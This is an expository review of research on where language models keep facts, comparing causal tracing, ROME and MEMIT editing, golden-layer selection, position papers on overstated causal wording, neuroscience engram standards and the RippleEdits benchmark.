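ROME changes a layer's output at the subject's last token, and attention in a later layer has to carry the new output to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Layer 28 is the last layer, so an edit there can't affect the answer unless the prompt ends with the subject.

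So the 94.7% comes almost entirely from comparing one layer where ROME can hardly work with others where it nearly always does. It doesn't help choose between layers 5 and 17. It also leaves only 5.3% of the variance for tracing to explain, so the 0.1 points that tracing adds are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

Many of the 652 facts have their strongest tracing effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could insert a new answer at almost any layer from 1 to 25. A layer therefore doesn't need a large tracing effect for a ROME edit to succeed there.

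### Scores that leave more to explain

If tracing predicted edit success poorly only because scores were high, it should predict better where scores vary more. Paraphrase scores vary a good deal, but for ROME on the usual editing problem, the layer explains 27.9% of their variance and tracing adds only 2.4 points. Even that gain may not mean that larger tracing effects go with better edits, because R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship. At most layers, larger tracing effects went with slightly *lower* overall scores (the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores). Rewrite scores had almost no relation to tracing, so paraphrase scores are a likely source of the negative trend.

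Neighborhood scores leave still more room. The layer explains 1.1% of their variance, and the layer and tracing effect together explain 1.5%.

Fine-tuning is the cleanest check because it uses the original rewrite score without ROME's very high success rate. For one-layer fine-tuning on the usual editing problem, the choice of layer leaves 24.4% of the variance in rewrite score unexplained. Adding the tracing results explains another 0.2 percentage points, less than a hundredth of that remainder. The ceiling on ROME's scores therefore makes the headline figures misleading, but it doesn't account for the main finding that tracing barely helps predict where edits succeed.

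There is a different gap in the evidence. The correlations compare different facts at the same layer, whereas an editor has one fact and wants to choose among layers. Take two invented facts, each edited at two layers:

| Fact | Layer | Tracing effect | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| A | 9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| B | 5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

For both facts, the layer with the larger tracing effect is the better one to edit, so choosing the layer by tracing would have worked. Yet within each layer, tracing effect and edit score are negatively correlated across the two facts, because fact B has the larger tracing effect but is harder to edit at every layer.

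The regressions have no term for how hard each fact is to edit, so they don't rule out this pattern. It could matter for paraphrase scores, but hardly for ROME's rewrite scores, which are nearly perfect at most layers.

The best layer to edit also depends on how success is scored. Hase and colleagues added a fourth score, which measures whether the edited model still assigns high probability to its old descriptions of the subject. This score tended to be best at later layers, while the others were mostly best at earlier ones. Including it in the overall average shrank the differences between layers and moved the best region slightly towards the middle of the network.

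### From editing back to storage

It is tempting to go a step further and conclude that tracing doesn't find where facts are stored. The argument would be:

1. If a layer stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing other layers.
2. Tracing effects don't show where editing works better.
3. So tracing effects don't show which layer stores the fact.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the experiments support the second premise reasonably well. The first, that storage is the best place to edit, is an assumption. An edit made elsewhere can override a stored fact, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how a ROME edit can act through a path the model doesn't normally use. The experiments are evidence against combining this assumption with the claim that tracing finds storage, but they don't show which of the two is false.

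Hase and colleagues mostly give up the second belief. Their introduction states that the assumption that one should edit the weights where knowledge is stored "turns out to be false". But this follows only if tracing has correctly found where the knowledge is stored, which is the other belief in question. The paper can put it this way because its use of "stored" shifts:

| Wording in the paper | What "stored" has to mean there |
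|---|---|
| An edit can "change how a fact is stored" (abstract) | The weights now make the model give a different answer |
| "stored in models, as measured by Causal Tracing" (summary of conclusions) | Restoring activations there brings back the answer |
| Edits succeed where the fact is "not actually stored" (discussion) | The same tracing result, now treated as the fact's real location |
| "Many layers could store a fact" (discussion) | An edit there would succeed |

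The abstract uses "stored" in two of these senses when it says that editing weights in one location can change how a fact is stored, even when existing methods suggest that the fact is stored in another. The sentence means that changing the weights at one layer can change the model's answer, even when restoring clean activations at that layer would not have brought the old answer back. If "stored" had the same meaning both times, it would be close to a contradiction.

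The wording in the summary of conclusions is the most careful of the four because it names the measurement. Readers who drop its last five words will mistake a result about two procedures for one about where facts are.

### Two questions, or many possible layers

The researchers suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions, one about where representations carry a fact and the other about where to intervene. If they are right, tracing results can be correct and still not help in choosing a layer to edit, and a successful edit can't confirm a tracing result, although many papers have used edits for that purpose.

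This explains why tracing results and edit success needn't agree, but not why edits work at so many layers. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the latter: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer might override what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they are right, it is unsurprising that tracing fails to separate one middle layer from another. The newer hypothesis covers a much wider range of layers, since ROME also succeeded at layers 1 and 25.

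The two papers disagree about whether this should be surprising, though both appear to draw on the same 2021 work on BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues. The ROME paper cites it for the finding that reordering layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite it for the finding that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Both findings could be true if neighboring layers are nearly interchangeable and distant ones are not. In that case, it is still puzzling that an edit at layer 1 works as well as one at layer 17.

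An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. They edited GPT2-XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany instead of South Africa. Tracing pointed to layer 7, but they edited layer 17, the default in their software. They report similar results at layer 7. In the original model, a token connected with South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely tokens at layer 39. In the edited model, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single hand-picked example, so it shows only what overriding might look like.

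### Average curves in newer models

In 2026, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* returned to comparing averages, in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words. The researchers used MEMIT to edit 500 facts at once within a window of four layers, moved the window through the network, and compared editing success at each position with the average tracing effect there. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the windows in the same order.

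The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect falls off after the early and middle layers, but edits keep working over a much broader range, so tracing missed many layers where edits would have worked. The low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the layer with the strongest tracing effect was a bad place to edit, because when edits do almost equally well at many layers, small differences decide their order.

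Measurement error in the traces is unlikely to explain Dream's low figure. In that model, the study's gradient-based method and its MLP knockouts each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing, so the localization methods agreed with one another while the editing results differed.

The rank correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA doesn't contradict the earlier result for GPT-J. The researchers traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only the average curves. Two smooth curves that both peak early and then decline will have a high rank correlation, even if the trace of a single fact doesn't predict where an edit to that fact will succeed. Overlapping windows also make each curve smoother.

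Tracing has its best record in predicting which token to edit, though Hase and colleagues note that the evidence for editing at the subject's last token doesn't come from comparing individual facts. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last token.

The main experiments therefore used the window of layers where edits worked best, chosen after trying every window.

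### One layer for every fact

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much an editor could gain by choosing the layer separately for each fact. They used a variant of ROME to edit three models at every layer on five datasets, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average, which they call a golden layer.

On most datasets, the golden layer did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, for example, rewrite accuracy on one dataset was 0.999 with the golden layer and 1.000 with the best layer for each fact. The main exception was WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the golden layer scored 0.826 in GPT-2 XL and 0.854 in Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.890 and 0.930 for the best layer for each fact. These comparisons make choosing a layer for each fact look better than it should, because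 the researchers picked each best layer after seeing the result of every edit.

This limits how much the gap in the GPT-J experiment can matter. Even knowing the best layer for each fact would usually improve rewrite accuracy very little, so tracing couldn't have improved it much either. But Datta and colleagues chose the best layers by rewrite accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show whether the best layer for paraphrases varies more from fact to fact.

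Trying every layer is slow, so they also propose a way to find a golden layer without making any edits. A gradient shows how the model's loss on an answer would change with small changes to its weights. For each layer L, the method computes

score(L) = Σ g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

where g_L is the gradient for that layer's weights, the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum runs over a sample of planned edits. A layer scores highly if changes to its weights strongly affect both answers in similar ways.

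In GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen this way had overall scores about 2% higher on average than the layers chosen by tracing. The largest gain with the ROME variant was on WikiBio, where rewrite accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.748, still well short of the golden layer's 0.826. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random and, in many comparisons, better than SaLEM, an older gradient-based method. So averaged traces contain some information about where to edit, but most of it seems to be about which region of a given model responds well to edits, and very little about where an individual fact is.

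The new formula includes the answer the edit is meant to insert, which tracing never uses. This fits the view that choosing an edit site is a separate question from finding the old fact. Datta and colleagues cite follow-up work as further evidence that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, but that work is Hase's own doctoral thesis, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

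### Editors that still choose layers by tracing

Many editing papers still rely on tracing. *Moir*, from July 2026, uses it to choose layers 9–14 in OLMo-2, 3–8 in Llama-3.1 and 12–17 in Qwen3. It studies how to protect a model's other abilities during thousands of edits and compares methods at the same layers, so its main result doesn't depend on these layers being the best ones. But the direct search in the study of diffusion models picked layers 1–4 for Llama-3, a close relative of Llama-3.1, so the two choices share only layers 3 and 4. Because the model versions and window sizes differ, this mismatch doesn't prove that tracing chose badly, but it is a reason to test the layers directly.

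Wang and colleagues use their averaged traces of rules to choose which layers to edit, with one group for formulas and descriptions and another for worked examples. If such a method works well, its success supports the traces only to the extent that it outperforms the same edits at other layers.

In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) depart furthest from golden layers, choosing layers separately for each edit in models that process both images and text. They attribute poor generalization partly to editing the same layers for every fact. Because they consider full tracing too slow to run for each edit, they instead apply the logit lens before and after each MLP layer at the last token of the prompt, and measure how much that layer raises the log-probability of the desired answer. They then edit the layers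 in the second half of the network that raise it most.

The desired answer is the correction, which the unedited model typically doesn't give, so the score measures which layers already push the model towards the new answer. That may well be useful for choosing where to edit, but it doesn't locate the old fact, although Gu and colleagues describe the chosen layers as critical to the fact.

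## How papers word their claims, and the stricter definitions proposed

In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues describe localization as finding the components where a piece of knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential". The word therefore covers two kinds of result, because researchers test decodability with probes and causal influence with interventions. The review adds that in knowledge editing, localization often means finding the MLP blocks that store the knowledge. Two position papers from earlier that year tried to measure how often researchers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow, and both propose stricter rules.

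### Three levels of causal claim

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade claims on a scale that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for questions about cause and effect. Let *h* be the activations at layer 6 and *y* the model's answer.

1. **Associational.** Do the activations go together with the answer? In symbols, P(y | h) ≠ P(y). A probe can show this.
2. **Interventional.** Does changing the activations change the answer, on average over a set of prompts? In symbols, P(y | do(h = h′)) ≠ P(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations instead of just observing them. Patching and ablation can show this.
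3. **Counterfactual.** For one particular prompt that the model has already answered, what would the answer have been if *h* had been *h′*?

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. For example, a probe might read "Seattle" from layer 6 because an earlier layer sends information about the city to layer 6 and, separately, to the end of the prompt. The association would be real, but changing layer 6 would not change the answer.

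### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim got one grade for its method and another for its wording. Phrases such as "predicts" and "is decodable from" put a claim at the first level, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" at the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "stores" at the third. Causal tracing, ablation and ROME edits all count as second-level methods. The score for overstatement is

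gap = max(0, level of wording − level of method)

A paper has a gap of 1 (3 − 2) if it uses causal tracing and claims that a layer "stores" a fact, and a gap of 2 (3 − 1) if it trains a probe and claims that the model "encodes" something.

Of the 185 claims that could have a gap, 99 (53.5%) did. The gap was one level for 76 of them and two levels for 23. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the strong wording. The rate fell to 47.0% under a more lenient count, which counted 12 of these claims as having no gap because the gap depended only on a conventional phrase, such as calling something "the" circuit.

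The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then graded the same claims using one fixed set of instructions, and their rates varied widely.

| Who graded, and how | Claims worded too strongly |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, main grading | 53.5% |
| Opus 4.5, main grading, lenient count | 47.0% |
| Opus 4.5, fixed instructions | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, the lowest of the seven | 34.4% |
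| Mistral Large, the highest of the seven | 65.6% |

The seven models' grades agreed reasonably well on methods (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on wording (0.56, below the 0.6 threshold set in advance for substantial agreement). All seven gave the same wording grade to only 34.4% of the claims. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the grades were right, because the models have probably all learned the field's habits from the same papers.

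The study provides little evidence about facts in particular. Only three of the 50 papers were about localizing knowledge, and they supplied ten claims. Their average rate was 50%, compared with 64% for the 16 papers on circuits, but with so few claims the difference could easily be due to chance.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could take from the wording, and a hedged claim such as "may encode" got the same grade as "encodes", though the grader noted an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 cases. Several other groups had replicated the results of one of the papers with overstated wording.

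### Why "stores" goes beyond causal tracing

All the graders saw worked examples, including an unnamed paper that used causal tracing and weight editing and described its results with words like "stores" and "contains". Joshi and colleagues argue that these methods show only that intervening on certain components changes the model's answer. "Stores" implies that something in the component is the fact, and therefore that the component is necessary for that fact and specific to it. The paper also states that components "mediate" factual predictions, which Joshi and colleagues consider an accurate description of the evidence.

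That is a good reason to treat "stores" as a stronger claim than a tracing result, but a weaker reason to call the difference counterfactual. In medicine, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. A language model is a program, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, as causal tracing does. The researcher can therefore answer some third-level questions directly, at least for the changes made. Causal tracing does not establish whether the place is necessary, specific or unique, and each of those needs a different experiment.

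The grading is also strict about the word "necessary". If a paper calls a component necessary because removing it eliminates the behaviour, the instructions still count a gap of one level. They reserve the third level for tests showing that no alternative could produce the behaviour. Many researchers use "necessary" to mean only that removing the component eliminates the behaviour, which the ablation fully supports.

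The grading instructions put "encodes" at the third level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an *associational* claim. The pilot study therefore gave the largest possible gap to a paper that trains a probe and writes "encodes", though the paper has no gap by the checklist. The overall rate would fall if the study had graded the word as the checklist does. "Stores" would still overstate the evidence from restoring an answer, since that doesn't test what happens when the supposed store is removed.

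### Assumptions that papers leave out

Researchers can choose their verbs carefully and still not explain why their experiment supports their conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, separate two questions that papers tend to merge: what changed when the researchers intervened, and why that change identifies one mechanism and not another. Answering the second question requires assumptions, and Lin and Liu looked for papers that state them.

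They first examined ten papers on circuits, learned features, probing and related methods. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Only two, including *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, clearly separated whether a method succeeds on such a measure from whether the causal claim holds, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

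Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people coding each one, and again found no section on assumptions. This adds almost nothing to the first result, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year, and such a section would be in the main text. The larger audit is more informative about how papers present their evidence in abstracts. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 used a measure of success in place of a stated assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

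Neither sample can show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, only one person coded them, and none is mainly about where models keep facts. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict test, because a paper can state its assumptions anywhere.

Their proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where authors who claim that a policy caused an outcome must say what would have to be true for their data to show it. The custom hasn't ended disputes about causes, but it tells critics which assumption to attack. Lin and Liu would ask authors to:

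1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, that the patch doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant, and that the measured quantity reflects what the researcher cares about. All three are doubtful in causal tracing, because models have backup components, patches can work through dormant routes, and switching from probability to logit difference can change which of the subject's tokens looks most important.

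Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have substance. The rule doesn't apply to engineers who only want to report that an edit works and who describe it without causal vocabulary.

### Three kinds of localization

Both position papers are about causal claims in general. A proposal from August 2026 deals specifically with "localized" and divides it into three separate claims, which roughly match the readout, restoration and edit sites described earlier.

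**Representational localization** means that a specified readout can reliably recover the knowledge from a small set of units, when tested on new examples and compared with suitable controls. Other units may carry the same information, so the stronger claim that it is mainly in the chosen units requires them to be more informative than the rest of the model, or than other sets of the same size.

**Causal localization** means that intervening on a small set of units changes how the model expresses the knowledge, without damaging the model generally. The researcher has to say which intervention they used and whether it tests necessity, sufficiency or both.

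**Editable localization** means that editing only a small region of the model's own weights can change the knowledge. The new answer should carry over to related prompts, and unrelated facts should stay the same. To claim that one region is special, the researcher has to compare it with other regions, using the same update type, procedure and budget.

The budget is how much of the model the researcher may read, alter or edit, together with a rule for counting it. Four neurons, one direction and five layers are all budgets, but they are in different units, so it makes no sense to say that a fact is "more localized" in one direction than in four neurons. Even within one unit, testing a single budget can be misleading, because a probe restricted to 10 neurons might do badly while one restricted to 100 does well.

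A complete claim specifies the target, the kind of localization, the units, the budget and the procedure. For the Space Needle, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | That the Space Needle is in Seattle, tested on 20 wordings of a sentence to complete |
| Kind of localization | Causal, testing sufficiency |
| Units | Outputs of MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-J |
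| Budget | Five adjacent layers |
| Procedure | Add noise to the subject, restore clean outputs, measure the probability of "Seattle" |

Benz and colleagues got different layers from two sentences about the same landmark, so "the Space Needle fact" isn't a precise enough target. The proposal in the first row treats a piece of knowledge as whatever a stated collection of questions tests. This makes the target measurable, but the result then depends on the choice of questions. If the collection contains only sentences to complete, it can't show whether the same units matter in multiple-choice questions.

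The definition of causal localization lets every fact pass a sufficiency test with a budget of one vector, because restoring the last token's vector in the last layer always works. The definition of editable localization avoids this problem by requiring a comparison with other regions. Wang and Veitch showed that this comparison is needed by getting equally good results from randomly chosen heads. Causal claims need a similar comparison, which should exclude places that would pass the test for any fact.

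None of the three kinds defines "stored". A paper could establish all of them for one layer without showing whether the layer supplies the fact or passes on what earlier layers supplied. Separating them is still useful because a result of one kind doesn't prove another. Hase and colleagues compared causal and editable localization directly, but so far hardly anyone has tested whether the places where a probe reads a fact best are also good places to edit it.

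### Naming the quantity

Joshi and colleagues want authors to start from the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For the Space Needle, one estimand is the average rise, over a given set of prompts and random noise, in the probability of "Seattle" when a researcher restores the outputs of MLP layers 4 to 8 at the token "le". Another is the accuracy of a probe for the city at layer 6. Each has a definite value that two research groups could measure and compare. "How strongly layer 6 stores the fact" has no definite value until someone specifies how to measure it.

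Researchers using their checklist then state what level of evidence the method provides, what level the claim needs, which alternative explanations remain, how they varied the experiment, and which models and tasks the result covers. If the claim needs a higher level than the method provides, the researchers should run another experiment or weaken the wording.

The item about alternatives depends on what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, layer 6 might supply "Seattle", or it might pass on a signal from layer 3. Restoring layer 6 would bring the answer back in either case, so repeating the restoration on more prompts can't decide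 between the two hypotheses. Meng and colleagues came closer to separating them by freezing the MLP outputs, which tested whether the later layers had to do anything with the restored information.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model's behaviour requires finding only the right group of directions, while editing its knowledge requires finding the individual elements. They present the minimum needed for reliable editing as an open question. The requirement for editing seems too strong for ordinary edits, since ROME can insert a new answer at almost any layer of GPT-J. It is more plausible for an edit that should also change everything that follows from the fact.

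### What neuroscientists require of a memory trace

Neuroscientists have had the same problem for much longer. In 1904 the German biologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" for the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (2025), Karl Lashley failed to find engrams in rats, and researchers largely stopped looking for them until his students revived the idea.

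*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (2014) sets out three types of evidence that a claim about a mechanism normally needs. All three have counterparts in research on language models:

| Evidence | In the brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The same cells are active during learning and recall | A probe reads the fact from activations |
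| Blockade | Silencing the cells impairs the memory (necessity) | Ablating a component removes the answer |
| Mimicry | Activating the cells artificially brings the memory back (sufficiency) | Restoring activations brings the answer back |

*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) credits Sheena Josselyn and Susumu Tonegawa with the modern definition of an engram as lasting changes in a particular population of cells that arise from learning and allow later recall. Inhibiting the cells should impair recall, and reactivating them should produce it. Researchers who have observed only that certain cells are active are supposed to call them an "ensemble". Language model researchers have no agreed equivalent of this weaker term, so they can easily describe a component that only correlates with a fact as the place that "stores" it.

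By these standards, causal tracing provides mimicry without blockade, and a probe provides only correlation. Elhelo and colleagues went further by training masks for necessity, sufficiency and specificity together. Yona and colleagues came close to a full engram experiment. They found all three kinds of evidence for their entity cells, but they think the cells only give access to facts held elsewhere. Correlation, blockade and mimicry show that a part is involved in recall, but a part that only looks up the fact can pass all three tests.

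The other half of the definition, lasting changes that arise from learning, is better for distinguishing a store from an access point. A language model's lasting changes are in its weights, and researchers can keep exact copies of the weights from before and after the model learns a fact. But ordinary training changes all the weights at once, and when Chang and colleagues planted information in a few weights, they chose the location themselves rather than letting normal training determine it.

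Another weakness of mimicry is that the behavior it produces may not come from remembering. Tonegawa's group tagged the neurons that were active in mice during fear conditioning and later reactivated them with light. The mice froze, as they do when they remember something frightening. The same activation didn't have this effect in mice without fear conditioning, or in mice conditioned in a different setting. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) objects that the mice may have frozen because they felt afraid without remembering anything, or because they noticed something unexpected. Only remembering would support the claim about memory, and mice can't report why they froze.

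A restored "Seattle" is similarly ambiguous. The restored activations may carry the Space Needle's location, or they may just raise the probability of large American cities. This is much easier to investigate in a model than in a mouse. Researchers can check whether "Chicago" and "Boston" also become more probable, and whether the same activations help the model answer other questions about the Space Needle.

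### The case for loose words

Strict definitions have drawbacks, and loose wording has sometimes helped this field. The key-value picture of MLP layers led Meng and colleagues to ROME, which works as an editor even if the layers don't hold facts in that form. The word "stored" also implied that editing should work best where tracing finds the fact, and Hase and colleagues learned something by testing this. A cautious phrase such as "restoring these activations raises the answer's probability" would not have suggested that experiment.

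Joshi and colleagues discuss a more general version of this view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025). On this view, researchers should choose practical tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. What a word like "feature" or "stored" refers to then matters less than whether work that uses it produces better tools for monitoring and editing models.

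Some philosophy of science also supports tolerance. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network has no single correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating only one of them as real, and the best level of description depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. If so, neurons, directions and whole layers could all be legitimate units for describing a fact.

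Researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a dog's ear. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends that they distinguish a representation's vehicle (the internal part that carries the information) from its content (what the information is about). A reader replied that this double use may be too established to stop, and that it might be less confusing than using "feature" both for what researchers find from local statistics and for what they find from its effect on the whole computation.

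The distinction between content and vehicle is still useful for facts. The content "the Space Needle is in Seattle" has no location in GPT-J. A vehicle for that content could have a location, and there may be several vehicles. The question "Where is the fact?" makes it easy to assume that there is exactly one.

The main danger of metaphors is that readers accept the assumptions that come with them. Williams and colleagues give the example that researchers sometimes describe their aim as carving neural networks at their joints, which assumes that networks divide naturally into parts. "Stored" likewise suggests a separate item that sits in one place until something fetches it. Additive recall, overlapping neurons and successful edits at many layers each count against some part of that picture, but a reader who knows only the word will still assume all of it.

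Usefulness isn't a complete defence either. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that knowing when it will requires some idea of why the method works. An edit that succeeds on the test prompt may fail on a reworded one. Joshi and colleagues accept weaker evidence for exploration but not for uses where safety is at stake. Loose wording does much more harm when someone relies on it instead of running an experiment than when it only suggests which experiment to run next. For example, a company that has to remove a private address from a model might read "stored in layer 6" and conclude that editing layer 6 is enough.

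### One concept for every test?

Hempel objected that strict operational definitions leave science with too many concepts, and his objection applies to causal tracing. A researcher can hide the subject with noise or with another subject, measure probability or logit difference, restore one, five or ten layers, and restore the whole vector, the MLP outputs or the attention outputs. These choices give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 kinds of localization, even with the same prompt. If each were a separate concept, no paper could confirm or contradict another unless both used the same procedure.

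The usual reply is that Bridgman let different procedures share a name when their results agree. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, causal tracing, gradient-based scores and MLP knockouts agree in LLaDA and Dream, so they can share a name by that standard. Their agreement is convincing because the methods rest on different assumptions, so an error in one is less likely to appear in the others. Editing results matched them only weakly in Dream, so "the best place to edit" should keep a separate name.

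Agreement between methods supports a shared name only at the resolution researchers have tested. This comparison used windows of ten layers and averaged over many facts, which hides small differences between methods. It doesn't show that the three methods would choose the same layer for a single fact, such as one about the Space Needle.

Besides agreement, Cronbach and Meehl asked that a measure be unrelated to the things it is meant to be distinct from. A method for locating facts should therefore give a different result when the model is doing something other than recalling a fact. The search for knowledge neurons does poorly on this test because it finds grammar neurons in the same layers. Causal tracing does better, since Saynova and colleagues got a different pattern for exact recall than for guesses and shortcuts.

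## What stricter definitions change in the published conclusions

Stricter definitions would require many sentences in particular papers to change, even though the data stay the same. Five claims, in these or similar words, are typical of research on facts in language models.

| Usual claim | Test that researchers ran | Sentence the test supports | Further test the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
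| Facts are stored in middle MLP layers | They hid the subject with noise and restored the outputs of ten MLP layers at a time | Restoring middle MLP outputs at the subject's last token brings back part of the answer's lost probability | Show that these layers supply the fact instead of passing it on, and that removing what they supply removes the fact in every wording and format |
| A fact has its knowledge neurons | They scored BERT's neurons on several wordings and zeroed about four per fact | Zeroing these neurons makes the right answer less probable | Find the same neurons from new wordings, and show that removing them usually changes the answer |
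| Recall happens at the subject's last token | They read tokens off the subject's vector, zeroed early MLP outputs and blocked attention, using prompts the model got right | Attributes of the subject build up at that token, and attention at the end of the prompt often extracts one | Repeat the test in other question formats and on questions the model gets wrong |
| Many facts are stored outside the edited layers | They compared each fact's tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there | ROME can insert a new answer at layers where restoring activations does little | Establish where the fact is without using tracing, then compare edits there with edits elsewhere |
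| An edit updates the stored fact | They edited a layer and tried the same prompt, rewordings and prompts about other subjects | The model gives the new answer to this prompt and to many rewordings | Check that the fact's consequences change too, that other facts about the subject don't, and that the old answer stays away after more training |

### Disagreements that disappear

In their restated forms, the first and fourth claims can both be true of the same fact, though they seem to set Meng and colleagues against Hase and colleagues. For example, restoring activations might work best at layer 15 while ROME can also insert a new answer by editing layer 5. Hase and colleagues disputed only that tracing results show which layer is best to edit.

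Whether the model trained on single biographies "knows" an invented person's employer is a verbal question too, since nobody disputes which tests it passes.

Some conclusions stay the same under stricter definitions because they never depended on a location. The estimate of about 2 bits per parameter concerns a model's total knowledge, and the reversal curse concerns the direction of a question. The finding that tracing barely predicts edit success also stands, because it compares two measurements and doesn't depend on how storage is defined. The finding that ROME works as an editor by the standard of its original tests is also unchanged.

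### The disagreement that remains

Researchers still disagree about whether a model uses the same small set of parameters for a given fact across wordings and tasks. Stricter definitions won't settle this, because the two sides expect different experimental results. If such a set exists, removing it should make the model fail on that fact in every wording and task without affecting other facts.

Elhelo and colleagues make a statistical argument against a shared store, in addition to their masks and training experiments. They tried to write the log-probability of each correct answer as the sum of one number for the fact and one for the question format. If the sum fit, a fact that scored two points higher than another on open questions would also score two points higher on multiple choice. It didn't fit at any checkpoint in training. In the final model, 23% of the variance came from particular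 combinations of fact and format.

That is a substantial share, but a single store could produce some of it. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so two facts whose probabilities differ a lot on open questions may both be close to 1 on multiple choice. The gap between them then shrinks even if both formats use the same store.

The separation is also uneven across formats. Elhelo and colleagues scored how cleanly they could remove a fact in one format, with 0 meaning the target disappeared and nothing else changed. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for formats in which it chooses or verifies one. A higher score can mean that formats share components, or just that the mask failed to remove its target.

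For a more direct test, researchers would reverse the goal of the search and look for a small mask that removes one fact in *all* formats and wordings. They would also penalize damage to other facts about the same subject, because without that penalty the search could find something like the subject's entity cell instead.

### Does an edit change a fact or an answer?

If an edit changes a fact, whatever follows from the fact should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. They scored only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and used only test questions for which the model already had the relevant knowledge.

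One of their examples adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows GPT-2 XL's results on four kinds of question after ROME edits, averaged over recent, random and popular facts.

| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
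| The same fact, reached through something else | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

Edits carried over much better to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with accuracy of at least 86.8% for every model and method.

A model could fail the first three kinds of question because it reasons badly, regardless of the edit. To check this, the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For popular subjects, LLaMA 7B then got 57.2% of logical consequences right, compared with 22.0% after ROME edits. The model can evidently work out many more consequences of a fact when it reads the fact in the prompt than when ROME writes it into the weights.

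The last row of the table covers questions that the model answered correctly before ROME edited it. After the edit, the model got more than 60% of them wrong. In the original ROME tests, edits mostly left facts about *other* subjects unchanged. The damage probably falls on the edited subject because ROME computes its key from the subject's name, without the relation. An edit meant for Prince's siblings therefore also changes the layer's output when the model is asked about Prince's mother.

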